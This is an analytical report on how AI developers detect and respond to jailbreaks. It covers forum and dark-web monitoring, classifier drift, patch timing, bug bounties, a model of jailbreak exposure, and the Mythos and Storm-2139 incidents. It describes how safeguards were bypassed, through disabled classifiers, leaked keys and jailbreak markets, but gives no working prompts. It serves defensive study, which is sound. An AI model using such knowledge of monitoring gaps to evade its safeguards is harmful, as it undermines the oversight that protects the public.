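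Still, the results show that a response doesn't have to increase false alarms. Retraining cut the share of harmless prompts in one role-playing style that Sangfor's guardrail wrongly blocked from 67% to less than 2%. Ming and colleagues achieved this by including harmless samples in the same style, so the guardrail could not simply learn to block the style.

The human check was deliberately kept at the start to make the system harder to poison. Without it, planted forum posts could teach the next classifier to make mistakes.

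Whether a few days is fast enough depends on the attack. Anthropic assumes, with some uncertainty, that a novice trying to build a biological or chemical weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a repair within ten days could still interrupt the project. A criminal who wants one piece of malware may need only an afternoon. Peng and colleagues make the more general point that rapid response suits attacks in which a single failure does little harm.

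### Attacks that change over time

Even without a sudden attack, a classifier gets worse as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones covering February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

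The researchers then retrained the detector every week without asking anyone to label the new prompts. They had the current detector label that week's prompts and trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. With false alarms held at 0.1%, this method caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on correct labels every week gave the same result.

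Self-labelling depends on having enough human labels at the start. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while correct labels still gave a detection rate of 99.8%.

The data also make the task look easier than it probably is. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts from votes on a website that ranked jailbreaks, rather than taking them from real traffic. They drew ten a day from a pool of only 76 texts and added harmful questions, so the same texts recurred often. They also treated the day when a jailbreak had the most votes as the day it appeared, which leaves out the early spread that a monitoring team most wants to catch.

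Self-labelling has a more basic weakness. If the detector mistakes a new jailbreak for a harmless prompt, the next version learns the same mistake. A confirmed forum report can correct the mistake because its label comes from outside the detector.

Piet and colleagues built a second tool that finds new jailbreaks in traffic by what they do. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the tool tries it with ten other harmful questions, much as an engineer would test a jailbreak posted on a forum. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the tool flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak. On two types of machine-generated attack that were absent from the training data, the tool caught 51% and 79% of successful attacks, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector.

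Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a way to notice a change sooner. Software compares the latest 100 or 200 scores that a safety classifier gives to prompts with those from a normal period, and raises an alarm when the two sets differ too much. It detected 86.8% of the changes in the experiment, and the 100-score version took about 40 prompts on average to do so. These were drastic changes, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so a small campaign hidden in ordinary traffic would be harder to spot. On mixed production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common without recalibration.

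A company also needs to know whether a burst of attacks uses a method it has already seen. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal representation of each prompt to compare the last ten attack prompts with every known method. Their detector raises an alarm only if no known method fits for three checks in a row. It detected 46% of the unseen attack sources, and a version that used the full prompt history detected 65%.

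An alarm of this kind would be a good reason to search the forums, whereas a burst that matches a known method probably needs no new search. But the detectors missed so many new sources that a company shouldn't stop reading forums just because no alarm has gone off.

### Choosing a response

Anthropic says in its 2025 report that its response depends on the jailbreak's reach and quality, the resources needed, and the effect on legitimate users. The main options have different drawbacks, and attackers can learn something from most of them.

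| Response | Main cost | What attackers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the weakness | Staff time and more false alarms | Their method has stopped working |
| Watch quietly | The misuse continues | Nothing, until the company acts |
| Ban accounts | Some innocent customers may lose access, and the method still works | Which accounts the company has found |
| Restrict a feature or model | Legitimate users lose it too | The company takes the weakness seriously |
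| Do nothing | Harm, if the company has misjudged the threat | Nothing directly |

The Fable 5 case shows that a patch can inconvenience legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique reported by Amazon's researchers in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. The researchers' report included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If that comparison is fair, the patch interrupts programmers more often but withholds little that attackers couldn't get from other models.

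Restricting a whole model is far more disruptive. After the US government's export order, Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone from 12 June until 1 July. A company can often restrict less. CNAS lists limiting access to people with a verified identity as a possible response to a jailbreak. Anthropic already sends some biology requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Opus 5, and concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research for now.

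Doing nothing is reasonable when a claimed jailbreak doesn't unlock anything important. In the dispute over the June claim against Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must also give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. The test is sensible, though Anthropic is applying it to its own product.

Watching quietly is the hardest option to justify. A few days of observation can reveal more of the accounts in a network, and banning the first ten may only prompt the operator to replace them, as Alibaba did after a much larger ban. But the misuse continues in the meantime and may harm other people. That may be acceptable if the network is copying harmless answers, but much less so if it is writing ransomware. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

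Attackers usually notice a patch quickly. Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5, which is fair to honest customers but also tells attackers immediately that an attempt was blocked. A company can make it harder for attackers to work out what stopped them by releasing several changes together or banning accounts in batches, as online games often do with cheaters. It can also keep reading the forum, where complaints that a method has stopped working are some evidence that the patch works, and replies may show what people plan to try next.

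A simple rule for timing is to act if the probability of a campaign, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, is greater than the harm that acting would cause. Suppose that the false alarms from a patch would do a fifth as much harm as the patch would prevent. The company should then release the patch only if the probability of a campaign is above 20%. In the earlier example, the probability is 9% after a forum signal alone and 17% after two signals that often share one viral cause, which are both too low. After two independent signals it is 67%, which is high enough to release the patch.

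Preparing a patch costs much less than releasing it. Engineers can build and test a classifier as soon as a credible forum report arrives, run it in shadow mode, and release it if matching traffic appears. This recovers much of the lead time the company would otherwise lose by waiting for the second signal. If the harm would be a hundred times the cost of the patch, the threshold falls to 1%, and the forum report is enough to justify releasing it immediately.

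## Which organisations do the watching, and how do they share warnings?

Anthropic's investigators concentrate on people who use Claude, and the company pays outside firms to read forums and black markets. A forum report that leads to a fix at Anthropic is therefore likely to come from another company. Google and Microsoft sell threat intelligence, so they can do both jobs in-house.

### What Anthropic does itself and what it buys

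According to Anthropic's public *Threat Intelligence* page, the team that investigates misuse of Claude gets leads from detection tools, staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and open sources. The investigators work out what a user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. A tip from a forum can start an investigation, but most of the evidence will be in Anthropic's own logs.

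Anthropic describes its forum monitoring mainly in a different set of documents, about weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model might significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger safeguards the company added as a precaution, which included hiring threat intelligence vendors to look for universal jailbreaks in those fields, black markets for jailbreaks, and leaked access keys. The vendors' search covered more than the new classifiers did, since the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

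The keys that matter most belong to organisations that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers, because a thief could use one without needing a jailbreak. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions and that a few hundred other users had them, not counting US government customers with security clearances. Since November 2025, large organisations have received exemptions only for the employees who need them, which should reduce the number of exempt keys.

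Forum monitoring seems to have been a fairly late addition. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic expected to learn of new jailbreaks from its own classifiers or the bug bounty. When discussing jailbreaks, it mentioned threat intelligence only as something to share with partners.

Microsoft has read attackers' channels while investigating misuse of its own services. In February 2025 it named four members of a group that had used exposed customer credentials to get into AI services and resell access. Microsoft had already sued the group, and it said it had seen members discussing the lawsuit in channels it was monitoring. Google's threat intelligence arm, which reported the attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning, also tracks the underground market in AI tools. Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly describe accounts the companies have banned.

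The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's case for monitoring more closely than any rival's.

### How the vendors support Anthropic's safety argument

In Anthropic's safety argument, the main danger is a novice who uses a strong universal jailbreak to get long-term help with a weapon. The novice could find the jailbreak on the open internet, work it out alone or buy it. Abusing an exempt customer's key or stealing the model would avoid the classifiers altogether.

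The classifiers slow the discovery of jailbreaks. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. The vendors check whether anyone has published or is selling a jailbreak of that quality, and whether exempt keys have leaked. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, these checks counted towards the requirements for layered defence and monitoring.

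The vendors usually report that they have found nothing. These reports are useful only to the extent that the vendors have access to the places where a jailbreak would appear.

The vendors also help Anthropic test whether its bug bounty pays enough. In May 2025 the bounty for a universal jailbreak was between $1,500 and $26,000. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn up to $520 an hour. If criminals paid more than that, people who found jailbreaks would have a reason to sell them instead of reporting them. Anthropic said it would look for evidence of jailbreaks on sale and might raise the bounty if it found any. It also promised that a senior officer would investigate and act within 30 days of any change that seriously weakened its safety argument.

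By February 2026 the top payment was $45,000, or $900 an hour if the work took 50 hours, and more than 100 people were taking part each month. Anthropic did not explain the increase or publish a black-market price for comparison.

A seller can sell the same jailbreak many times, so the bounty should be compared with the seller's total income rather than the price of one copy. A hundred sales at $500 each would bring in $50,000, more than the top bounty, even though the price of each copy would seem harmlessly low. However, Anthropic argues that each extra buyer might report the jailbreak and claim the bounty. That risk should discourage sellers from selling widely, but a seller could still sell a few copies and then claim the bounty.

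Most prices researchers have seen on forums don't help with this check. ZeroFox quotes a forum member who said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram, but the price of a prompt for writing malware doesn't indicate the price of one that gets past the biological classifiers.

### Is a strong public jailbreak available one day in five?

In May 2025 Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. "Publicly known" meant that anyone could readily find it by searching the internet for a term like "jailbreak". Anthropic published no calculation behind the estimate, but a simple model shows what would have to be true for it to hold.

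Suppose that new public jailbreaks appear at random, at an average rate of λ per day. Each one works for D days, which is the time to notice it plus the time to repair the weakness. At any given moment, a working jailbreak exists unless none has appeared in the last D days. The average number appearing in D days is λD. If they appear independently of each other, the chance that none has appeared is exp(−λD), so:

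exposed share of time = 1 − exp(−λD)

If noticing and repairing a jailbreak takes seven days in total, a 20% share allows about 0.032 new jailbreaks a day, or one every 31 days. A 10% share allows one every 66 days. The table shows how these shares change with a faster or slower response.

| Days to notice and repair | One new jailbreak every 31 days | One new jailbreak every 66 days |
|---|---|---|
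| 5 | 15% | 7% |
| 7 | 20% | 10% |
| 14 | 36% | 19% |
| 30 | 62% | 36% |

Noticing a jailbreak two days sooner reduces exposure from 20% to about 15%, and so does repairing it two days sooner. Forum monitoring can only speed up the noticing, so it can't make up for a company taking a month to make repairs.

The record so far is better than the estimate in one respect. In the roughly nine months between the launch of the safeguards and the February 2026 report, Anthropic learned of no publicly known universal jailbreaks. At a rate of one every 31 days, it would have expected to see eight or nine, and the chance of seeing none would be well under one in a thousand. Even at one every 66 days, that chance would be only about 2%. By the usual statistical standard, nine months without one is compatible with a rate of up to about one every 90 days. At that rate, a seven-day response would leave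 exposure of at most about 7.5%.

This calculation assumes that someone notices every public jailbreak, which is fair because Anthropic defines public jailbreaks as easy to find. The assumption is much weaker for jailbreaks that circulate privately. The vendors found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces either, but Anthropic concedes that it can't easily tell whether there were none or the vendors had failed to get into the right places.

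The evidence that public jailbreaks are rare is better than the evidence that Anthropic could fix one quickly. Anthropic learned of jailbreaks through the bug bounty and outside testers, and it said these took longer to fix than it had hoped. It was still working on the most recent one in February. It did not say how long the repairs took, but if 30 days were typical, even one jailbreak every 90 days would mean exposure of 28%.

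The model also simplifies greatly. Response times vary, but the formula uses only their average, which a few long misses can raise a lot. If nine jailbreaks in ten last seven days and the tenth goes unnoticed for 90, the average is about 15 days. At one new jailbreak every 31 days, the exposed share then almost doubles, from 20% to 39%. A monitoring team therefore does much more good by finding the jailbreak that would otherwise last for months than by reporting the others a few hours sooner.

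Jailbreaks also don't appear independently, and they probably cluster around the release of a new model, when many people are trying to break it. Clustering reduces the number of days when at least one jailbreak works, because several work at once, but those days may also run together into a longer stretch, which suits a long project. On the other hand, Anthropic says that many of the jailbreaks it has seen exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may stop several of them.

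A bigger problem is that the share of exposed days may be the wrong thing to measure. If someone works on a weapon for 90 days while public jailbreaks are available 20% of the time, the chance that at least one is available at some point is about 95% in the seven-day example. A patient person could save up questions and ask them all in the week when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic thinks a novice would need continuing advice, in which case the 20% matters more. But it admits that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, in which case the 95% is the relevant figure.

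### Gaps that a forum search would not find

The estimate also allowed for classifier outages. In a footnote, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions as a result, it would treat that period as somewhat like one in which a universal jailbreak was available, only worse. It expected such periods to be rare.

A gap of this kind had opened that same month and lasted until April 2026. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says the biological classifiers were not running on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged.

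Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Only contractors could use the gap, so it doesn't disprove the estimate about public jailbreaks. But Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other unknown gaps of this kind now seemed more likely. A vendor searching for jailbreaks would probably have found no trace of this gap, because the contractors didn't need a jailbreak.

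The vendors' task included finding leaked keys, yet Anthropic learned of the most serious published case from an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, so almost all of the delay was in noticing it. The vendors may have had nothing to find, since people who use a stolen key themselves have no reason to advertise it.

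The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sensibly concludes from these cases that there is a good chance that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers actually avoided them. An analyst who reads such a claim on a forum should therefore ask which account and product the person used, as well as what the prompt was.

In May 2025 Anthropic called offline monitoring of its own traffic, in which larger classifiers check conversations afterwards, an important backstop. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority for biological and chemical weapons because the results were not "actionable enough". That left it more dependent on bounty hunters, outside testers and vendors to learn of jailbreaks in those fields. Anthropic also now considered jailbreaks that people find and keep to themselves a plausible route to a weapon, having called that route unlikely in 2025, though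 it still thought public jailbreaks were the more likely danger.

For computer security, the change seems to have gone in the opposite direction. Anthropic included offline monitoring among the safeguards for Fable 5 in July 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of that report, the company is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who now have zero retention. Anthropic's reason is that it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests.

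### In-house teams, vendors, researchers and governments

A vendor can offer access to criminals but may not know which leaks matter to an AI company, as ZeroFox's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak file shows. ZeroFox says it has direct access to criminals through covert channels, which an AI company might not want its own employees to cultivate. But one of the report's key findings was that the forum member claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Anthropic publishes those instructions itself and does not treat their disclosure as a security risk. An in-house analyst would have ignored that part of the claim and immediately examined the supposed way around the restrictions on hacking topics.

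The report ends with nine recommendations, including backups, strong passwords and email filtering. They are reasonable for an ordinary business, but none helps an AI developer test or block the jailbreak. Paying clients presumably get more specific advice.

One advantage of independent researchers is that there are many of them. Anthropic gives approved bounty hunters a free version of the model and can train its classifiers on their attempts. In return, they sign a confidentiality agreement. In the weapons programme, they work on eight set questions about biology, so the company learns a lot about those questions and much less about anything else. Some bounty hunters are also criminals. In September 2026, Anthropic described an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. The attacker apparently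 read bounty reports to prepare for attacks.

Government testers get unusually good access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave testers from the American and British government AI institutes its classifiers' scores so that they could concentrate on weak points. At critical times, the testers and Anthropic were in contact every day. thezvi concludes from the August Risk Report that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The access probably helped, so the institute's success doesn't show how quickly criminals without it would find the same weaknesses. Both institutes find weaknesses by testing models, which provides a different kind of warning from evidence that somebody is planning an attack.

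| Who watches | Best access | Main cost to the developer | Likely bias | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The company's own traffic and test models | Salaries | Rating its own product's failures as minor | Management |
| Hired vendor | Private channels and marketplaces | Contract fees | Making threats sound worse, to keep the contract | The client |
| Independent researcher | Public communities and their own experiments | Up to $45,000 per jailbreak | Exaggerating a find, for money or attention | Few people, beyond any confidentiality agreement |
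| Government tester | Details of the safeguards, and perhaps secret intelligence | Staff time | National priorities, which may differ from the company's | Ministers and legislators |

In-house teams are the easiest to make more accountable. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. The Next Web notes that the trust had not used this power as of August. A reviewer could look at what the vendors sent, which reports the company dismissed, and whether any of those later proved correct.

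A company can also use one group to estimate what another is missing. Suppose vendors find six working jailbreaks in a year and bounty hunters find ten, with three found by both. If the two groups search independently, the vendors have probably found roughly 30% of all jailbreaks, because they found three of the bounty hunters' ten. Their six finds would then put the total at about 20. The groups found 13 between them, so about seven remain unknown. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. In practice, easy jailbreaks attract both groups, so the true total is probably higher. The method also needs some overlap, and Anthropic's vendors had found no universal jailbreaks by February 2026.

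### How warnings travel between companies

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the same resellers hold accounts with more than one of them. A company that finds either can save the others time by warning them. Security firms already use the Traffic Light Protocol to specify who may see a warning. A sender labels a warning red if only the people in the conversation may have it, and amber, green or clear for progressively wider circulation. ZeroFox labelled its June report clear, so anyone could read it, including criminals.

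The largest AI developers share warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Most of what they share under the agreement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or how quickly.

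The Frontier Model Forum's public work on distillation gives some idea of what the companies are willing to say openly. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), published in February, describes five methods of copying a model. In one, the attacker gives the model a piece of reasoning and asks it to criticise and improve it. In another, the attacker asks the model to grade answers and explain the grades, which reveals how it judges quality. The brief warns that honest users do all of these things too.

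An engineer could use the brief to decide what sort of traffic to examine but couldn't use it to block anyone, because it names no attackers and contains no indicators such as network addresses or account patterns. Anthropic's own reports on distillation are much more specific.

Companies have understandable reasons to withhold the useful details. The full text of a jailbreak may also work on the recipient's model, and every extra copy could leak. Account records contain personal information, and a count of suspicious requests can reveal how much business a company does. Sharing also carries political risk. Reports of a jailbreak led to Fable 5's removal from the market in June 2026, and a developer that remembers this may hesitate to disclose a weakness in its newest model.

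That episode also shows that a government warning may contain little detail. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that the letter ordering the restrictions gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, but the government had given it only verbal evidence. A company needs at least one complete example of an attack to train a classifier on its variants.

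A shared severity scale would solve part of this problem, because a company could describe how serious a jailbreak is without sharing the prompt. Anthropic says it drafted its own scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, and the Forum's proposal of November 2026 could do the same across the industry. But the recipient learns only how urgently to look from a rating, so somebody still has to send the example, perhaps to two or three named engineers under a red label.

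Publishing can work when the information is no longer sensitive. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers had used hotel Wi-Fi to steal information and deliver malware. In September, Anthropic identified the same method in the work of a suspected Russian espionage group and described how the group used Claude to rebuild its tools whenever security software detected them. A defender who read both accounts would know what the attack looked like to its victims and why blocking one version of the malware would not stop the group for long. But Anthropic's account came two months after Microsoft's, which is slow for a warning.

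The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more formal arrangement, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks and electricity companies already have centres of this kind. Members report attacks to a central body, which can remove the victim's name and warn the rest. The plan focused the AI centre on critical infrastructure, so its likely members would be organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and power companies. The centre would be much more useful if it could both warn these organisations that an attack can hijack the assistant they have installed and give model developers the prompt used in the attack.

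Small developers rarely have their own analysts. They can read the public reports, or buy a guardrail from a company such as Cisco and receive its new detection rules. This protects them reasonably well against known methods, but probably not against a jailbreak that works only on their own model, since few vendors would have a reason to look for one.

Developers of open-weight models can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded. If someone runs a copy at home without a filter, D has no upper limit, and the copy is exposed effectively 100% of the time after the first good jailbreak. A warning is more useful to companies that host these models for paying customers, because they can put a classifier in front of the model the same day.

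## How much warning has this monitoring given, and what has it missed?

AI companies have published very little about how often forum monitoring warned them in time. Researchers in ordinary computer security have better measurements because they have compared forecasts with records of real attacks and counted both hits and misses.

### Forecasts from Twitter and the dark web

Every publicly known software flaw gets a CVE number, so researchers can match a post to the flaw it discusses. Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, used these numbers to test whether Twitter could reveal which flaws attackers were using. They collected 287,717 tweets that mentioned a CVE number between February 2014 and January 2015. Of the 5,865 flaws disclosed in that period, they found evidence of real attacks on 77, or 1.3%.

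The classifier combined the wording of the tweets, details of the accounts posting them, and public data about each flaw. At the chosen setting, 45% of its flags were correct, while the standard severity score never exceeded 9%. The classifier also flagged flaws a median of two days before the security company Symantec had a signature, the pattern its products use to recognise an attack.

The first tweet about a flaw came a median of ten days before the signature, but most of that time passed before the classifier had enough tweets to tell a dangerous flaw from a harmless one. In about a fifth of cases the first tweet came after the signature, so no early warning was possible. The two days may also overstate the lead time, because a signature's date shows when Symantec knew about an attack, and some victims may have known sooner.

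The classifier's best individual result was for Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. It flagged Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet, and attack traffic appeared 21 hours after the flaw became public, giving a lead of perhaps 18 hours. If only a quarter of its alerts had needed to be right, the classifier could have flagged Heartbleed within ten minutes.

In *Proactive Identification of Cybersecurity Threats Using Online Sources*, Almukaynizi (2019) criticises this study by Sabottke and colleagues for mixing earlier and later flaws in its training data, which let the classifier learn from flaws that came after the ones it had to predict. Sabottke and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and said that one year of data was too little to avoid it.

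Almukaynizi instead studied posts from more than 120 criminal hacking forums and marketplaces, many of them on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. Attackers used 306 (2.4%) of the 12,598 flaws published in 2015 and 2016. They used 52 (14%) of the 378 flaws mentioned on the criminal sites, almost six times the overall rate.

Someone reading all 120 sites would have found mentions of only 52 of the flaws that attackers used, or 17%. Many of those mentions also came late. Where the date of the first known attack was available, just over 60% of first mentions fell within 100 days before or after it. The rest came more than 100 days after the attack, up to 18 months later.

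Attackers used six of the 13 flaws mentioned in Russian posts but only 12 of the 112 mentioned in Chinese posts. These numbers are small, but they suggest a team with one translator should start with Russian.

Almukaynizi then built a model from the dark-web posts and three public databases, and tested it only on flaws published after its training data. At one setting, 45% of its alerts were right, and it caught 35% of the flaws that attackers used. At another, it caught 90% of them but also flagged 13% of the flaws that attackers didn't use. Attackers used only 1.2% of the flaws in this test, so about one alert in 13 would have been right at the second setting. Almukaynizi counted only four flaws in the test that came from the dark-web sites, so these scores mostly reflect the public databases.

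### The CAUSE programme

The most ambitious attempt at early warning was CAUSE, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded from 2016 to 2019. According to IARPA's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)*, the aim was to forecast attacks "significantly earlier than existing methods". In Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community*, IARPA's Jason Matheny said he hoped to use signals including attackers' chatter, the searches they run when mapping a network, and black-market prices for attack tools.

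Daly (2019) interviewed the programme's manager, Robert Rahmer, a month before the research ended. Rahmer said that social media signals had shown promise but were "weak signals individually", and that his teams were still working to combine them. He deferred questions about accuracy to the final analysis.

Some of the contractors published their own results. *DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that collected the CVE numbers posted on more than 400 forums and marketplaces each day, then applied rules learned from past attacks on two companies. A typical rule would be that when people on certain forums discuss a particular product, the company has a 40–50% chance of receiving a malicious email exactly three days later. The paper reports that the warnings came an average of three days before the attacks, and that the system beat random guessing by about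 45% for one company and 57% for the other on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage.

The raw counts are less impressive. The table totals the paper's results for the first company, a defence contractor, from July to September 2017. The random system issued warnings at the past rate of attacks, without using any forum data.

| | Warnings | Correct warnings | Share of warnings correct | Share of the 113 attacks caught |
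|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARKMENTION | 174 | 41 | 24% | 36% |
| Random guessing | about 73 | about 21 | about 29% | about 19% |

DARKMENTION caught twice as many attacks as the random system, but it issued more than twice as many warnings (174), and a smaller share of them were right. Its results for the second company, a financial firm, followed the same pattern. The random system would have caught more attacks if it had issued 174 warnings, but the paper does not test how many more. The dark-web posts may have improved the predictions, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

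The scoring was strict, since a warning counted only if it named the right type of attack and the right day, and an analyst might have found one useful even if it was a day off. However, one of the researchers worked for the company that supplied the forum data. A second CAUSE team reported in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018) that forecasts using signals from the dark web, blogs and social media were better than those made from a company's past attacks alone.

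A third paper, *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data* (2020), helps explain why forecasting is so hard. Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues point out that companies mostly want to predict the attacks that get past their defences, which are a tiny fraction of all attempts. Suppose attackers send 1,000 malicious emails on Monday and 2,000 on Tuesday, and a filter lets through one in a thousand at random. On average, one email will get through on Monday and two on Tuesday, but about four times in ten the company will see no increase. Using records from two organisations, the researchers found that attacks became less predictable by almost every measure as the filters removed more of them.

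### What paid intelligence adds

A company that buys threat intelligence from one leading vendor may miss much of what a known group of attackers is doing. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators that two leading vendors had published for 22 groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator did appear in both, the second vendor's customers received it, on average, more than a month after the first's.

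Across all indicators from five months of 2018, the researchers found that the second vendor had 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first had 1.3% of the second's. If the vendors searched independently, those figures would mean they had together found only about 14% of everything there was to find. They probably don't, because each learns a lot from its own customers' networks. The two may therefore see different attacks, and their true coverage could be higher. Even so, a customer who bought only one of these feeds would have missed a great deal.

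Free feeds didn't fill the gap, since fewer than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of the four that the researchers checked. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), an earlier comparison of public and commercial feeds, also found significant limitations. Volunteers sometimes do better. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a community that shared malicious web addresses during the pandemic. Abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58% of the domains on the community's whole blocklist but only 25% of those related to COVID-19. A group focused on one new threat can apparently find things that established services have missed, which is encouraging for specialists in AI.

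### Which of these results apply to AI?

The low base rate certainly applies to attacks on AI systems too, as does the trade-off between catching more attacks and raising more false alarms. Forum mentions probably also come late, because a criminal with a private method has good reason to use it before telling anyone, whether the target is a web server or a chatbot.

The accuracy figures apply less well to attacks on AI systems. Jailbreaks have no CVE numbers, so matching a post to an attack takes more work. But if a post contains a complete prompt, an engineer can test it within minutes, while a tweet about a software flaw often contains nothing to run. An AI company with good testing should therefore be able to do much better than 45% on posts with complete prompts.

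A short warning is also more useful to an AI company than to a software maker. When a software maker fixes a flaw, thousands of customers have to install the update, and some take months. A company that hosts its own model can change a classifier for all its users at once. Two days' warning might be enough for an AI company that has already prepared a patch, though it would be too little for a hospital that tests every update first.

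### Storm-2139 and Mythos

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for reselling stolen access to its AI services, along with instructions for making harmful images. According to its December 2024 court complaint, Microsoft noticed in July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate content that broke its rules. Its investigators later established that the keys were stolen. On the public record, Microsoft's first warning came from its own logs rather than from outside forums.

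Outside monitoring became useful after the court unsealed the case in January 2025. Microsoft watched the group's members guess at each other's identities and blame one another, and some suspected members emailed the company's lawyers to accuse others. This may have helped Microsoft name four of them in February, but by then the group had been operating for at least seven months.

In the Mythos case, few outsiders could read the forum where the warning signs appeared. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained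 access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that they belonged to a private Discord channel for finding information about unreleased AI models.

Accounts differ on how the group got in. The Next Web says they guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from a data leak at the AI startup Mercor. Both could be true, since the group would have needed both the model's address and permission to open it. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

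When Bloomberg published its story, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a contractor's systems. It did not say whether the report was Bloomberg's enquiry or an earlier tip. The incident is probably the contractor case in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, since the model, the contractors and the two-week period all match, though the Risk Report says the access came through a flaw that exposed a key. In both accounts, Anthropic learned of the access from outside, after it had begun, and there is no sign that a hired vendor reported it.

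Someone monitoring that Discord channel could have raised the alarm on the first day, or even earlier, given what the channel was for. But getting in would have been difficult, and a vendor looking for jailbreaks for sale would have had no reason to try. The Mercor leak was a better opportunity. According to The Decoder, the leaked information was publicly available, and Anthropic could have changed anything the leak revealed.

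### Has a forum warning ever come first?

None of the well-documented AI cases shows a company receiving a forum warning, acting on it, and then seeing the attack arrive, though some public cases match part of that sequence. Companies may have had such successes and kept them quiet to protect their sources.

| Case | Earliest known sign outside the company | How the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|
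| Storm-2139, 2024 | Not public | Misuse of customers' keys on its own service |
| Mythos, April 2026 | A private Discord channel, on 7 April or before | A report from outside, up to two weeks later |
| Fable 5 jailbreak file, June 2026 | A forum post one day after the model's release | Not public |
| Trim's attack scanner, June 2026 | A jailbreak guide on a forum in March | Not public |

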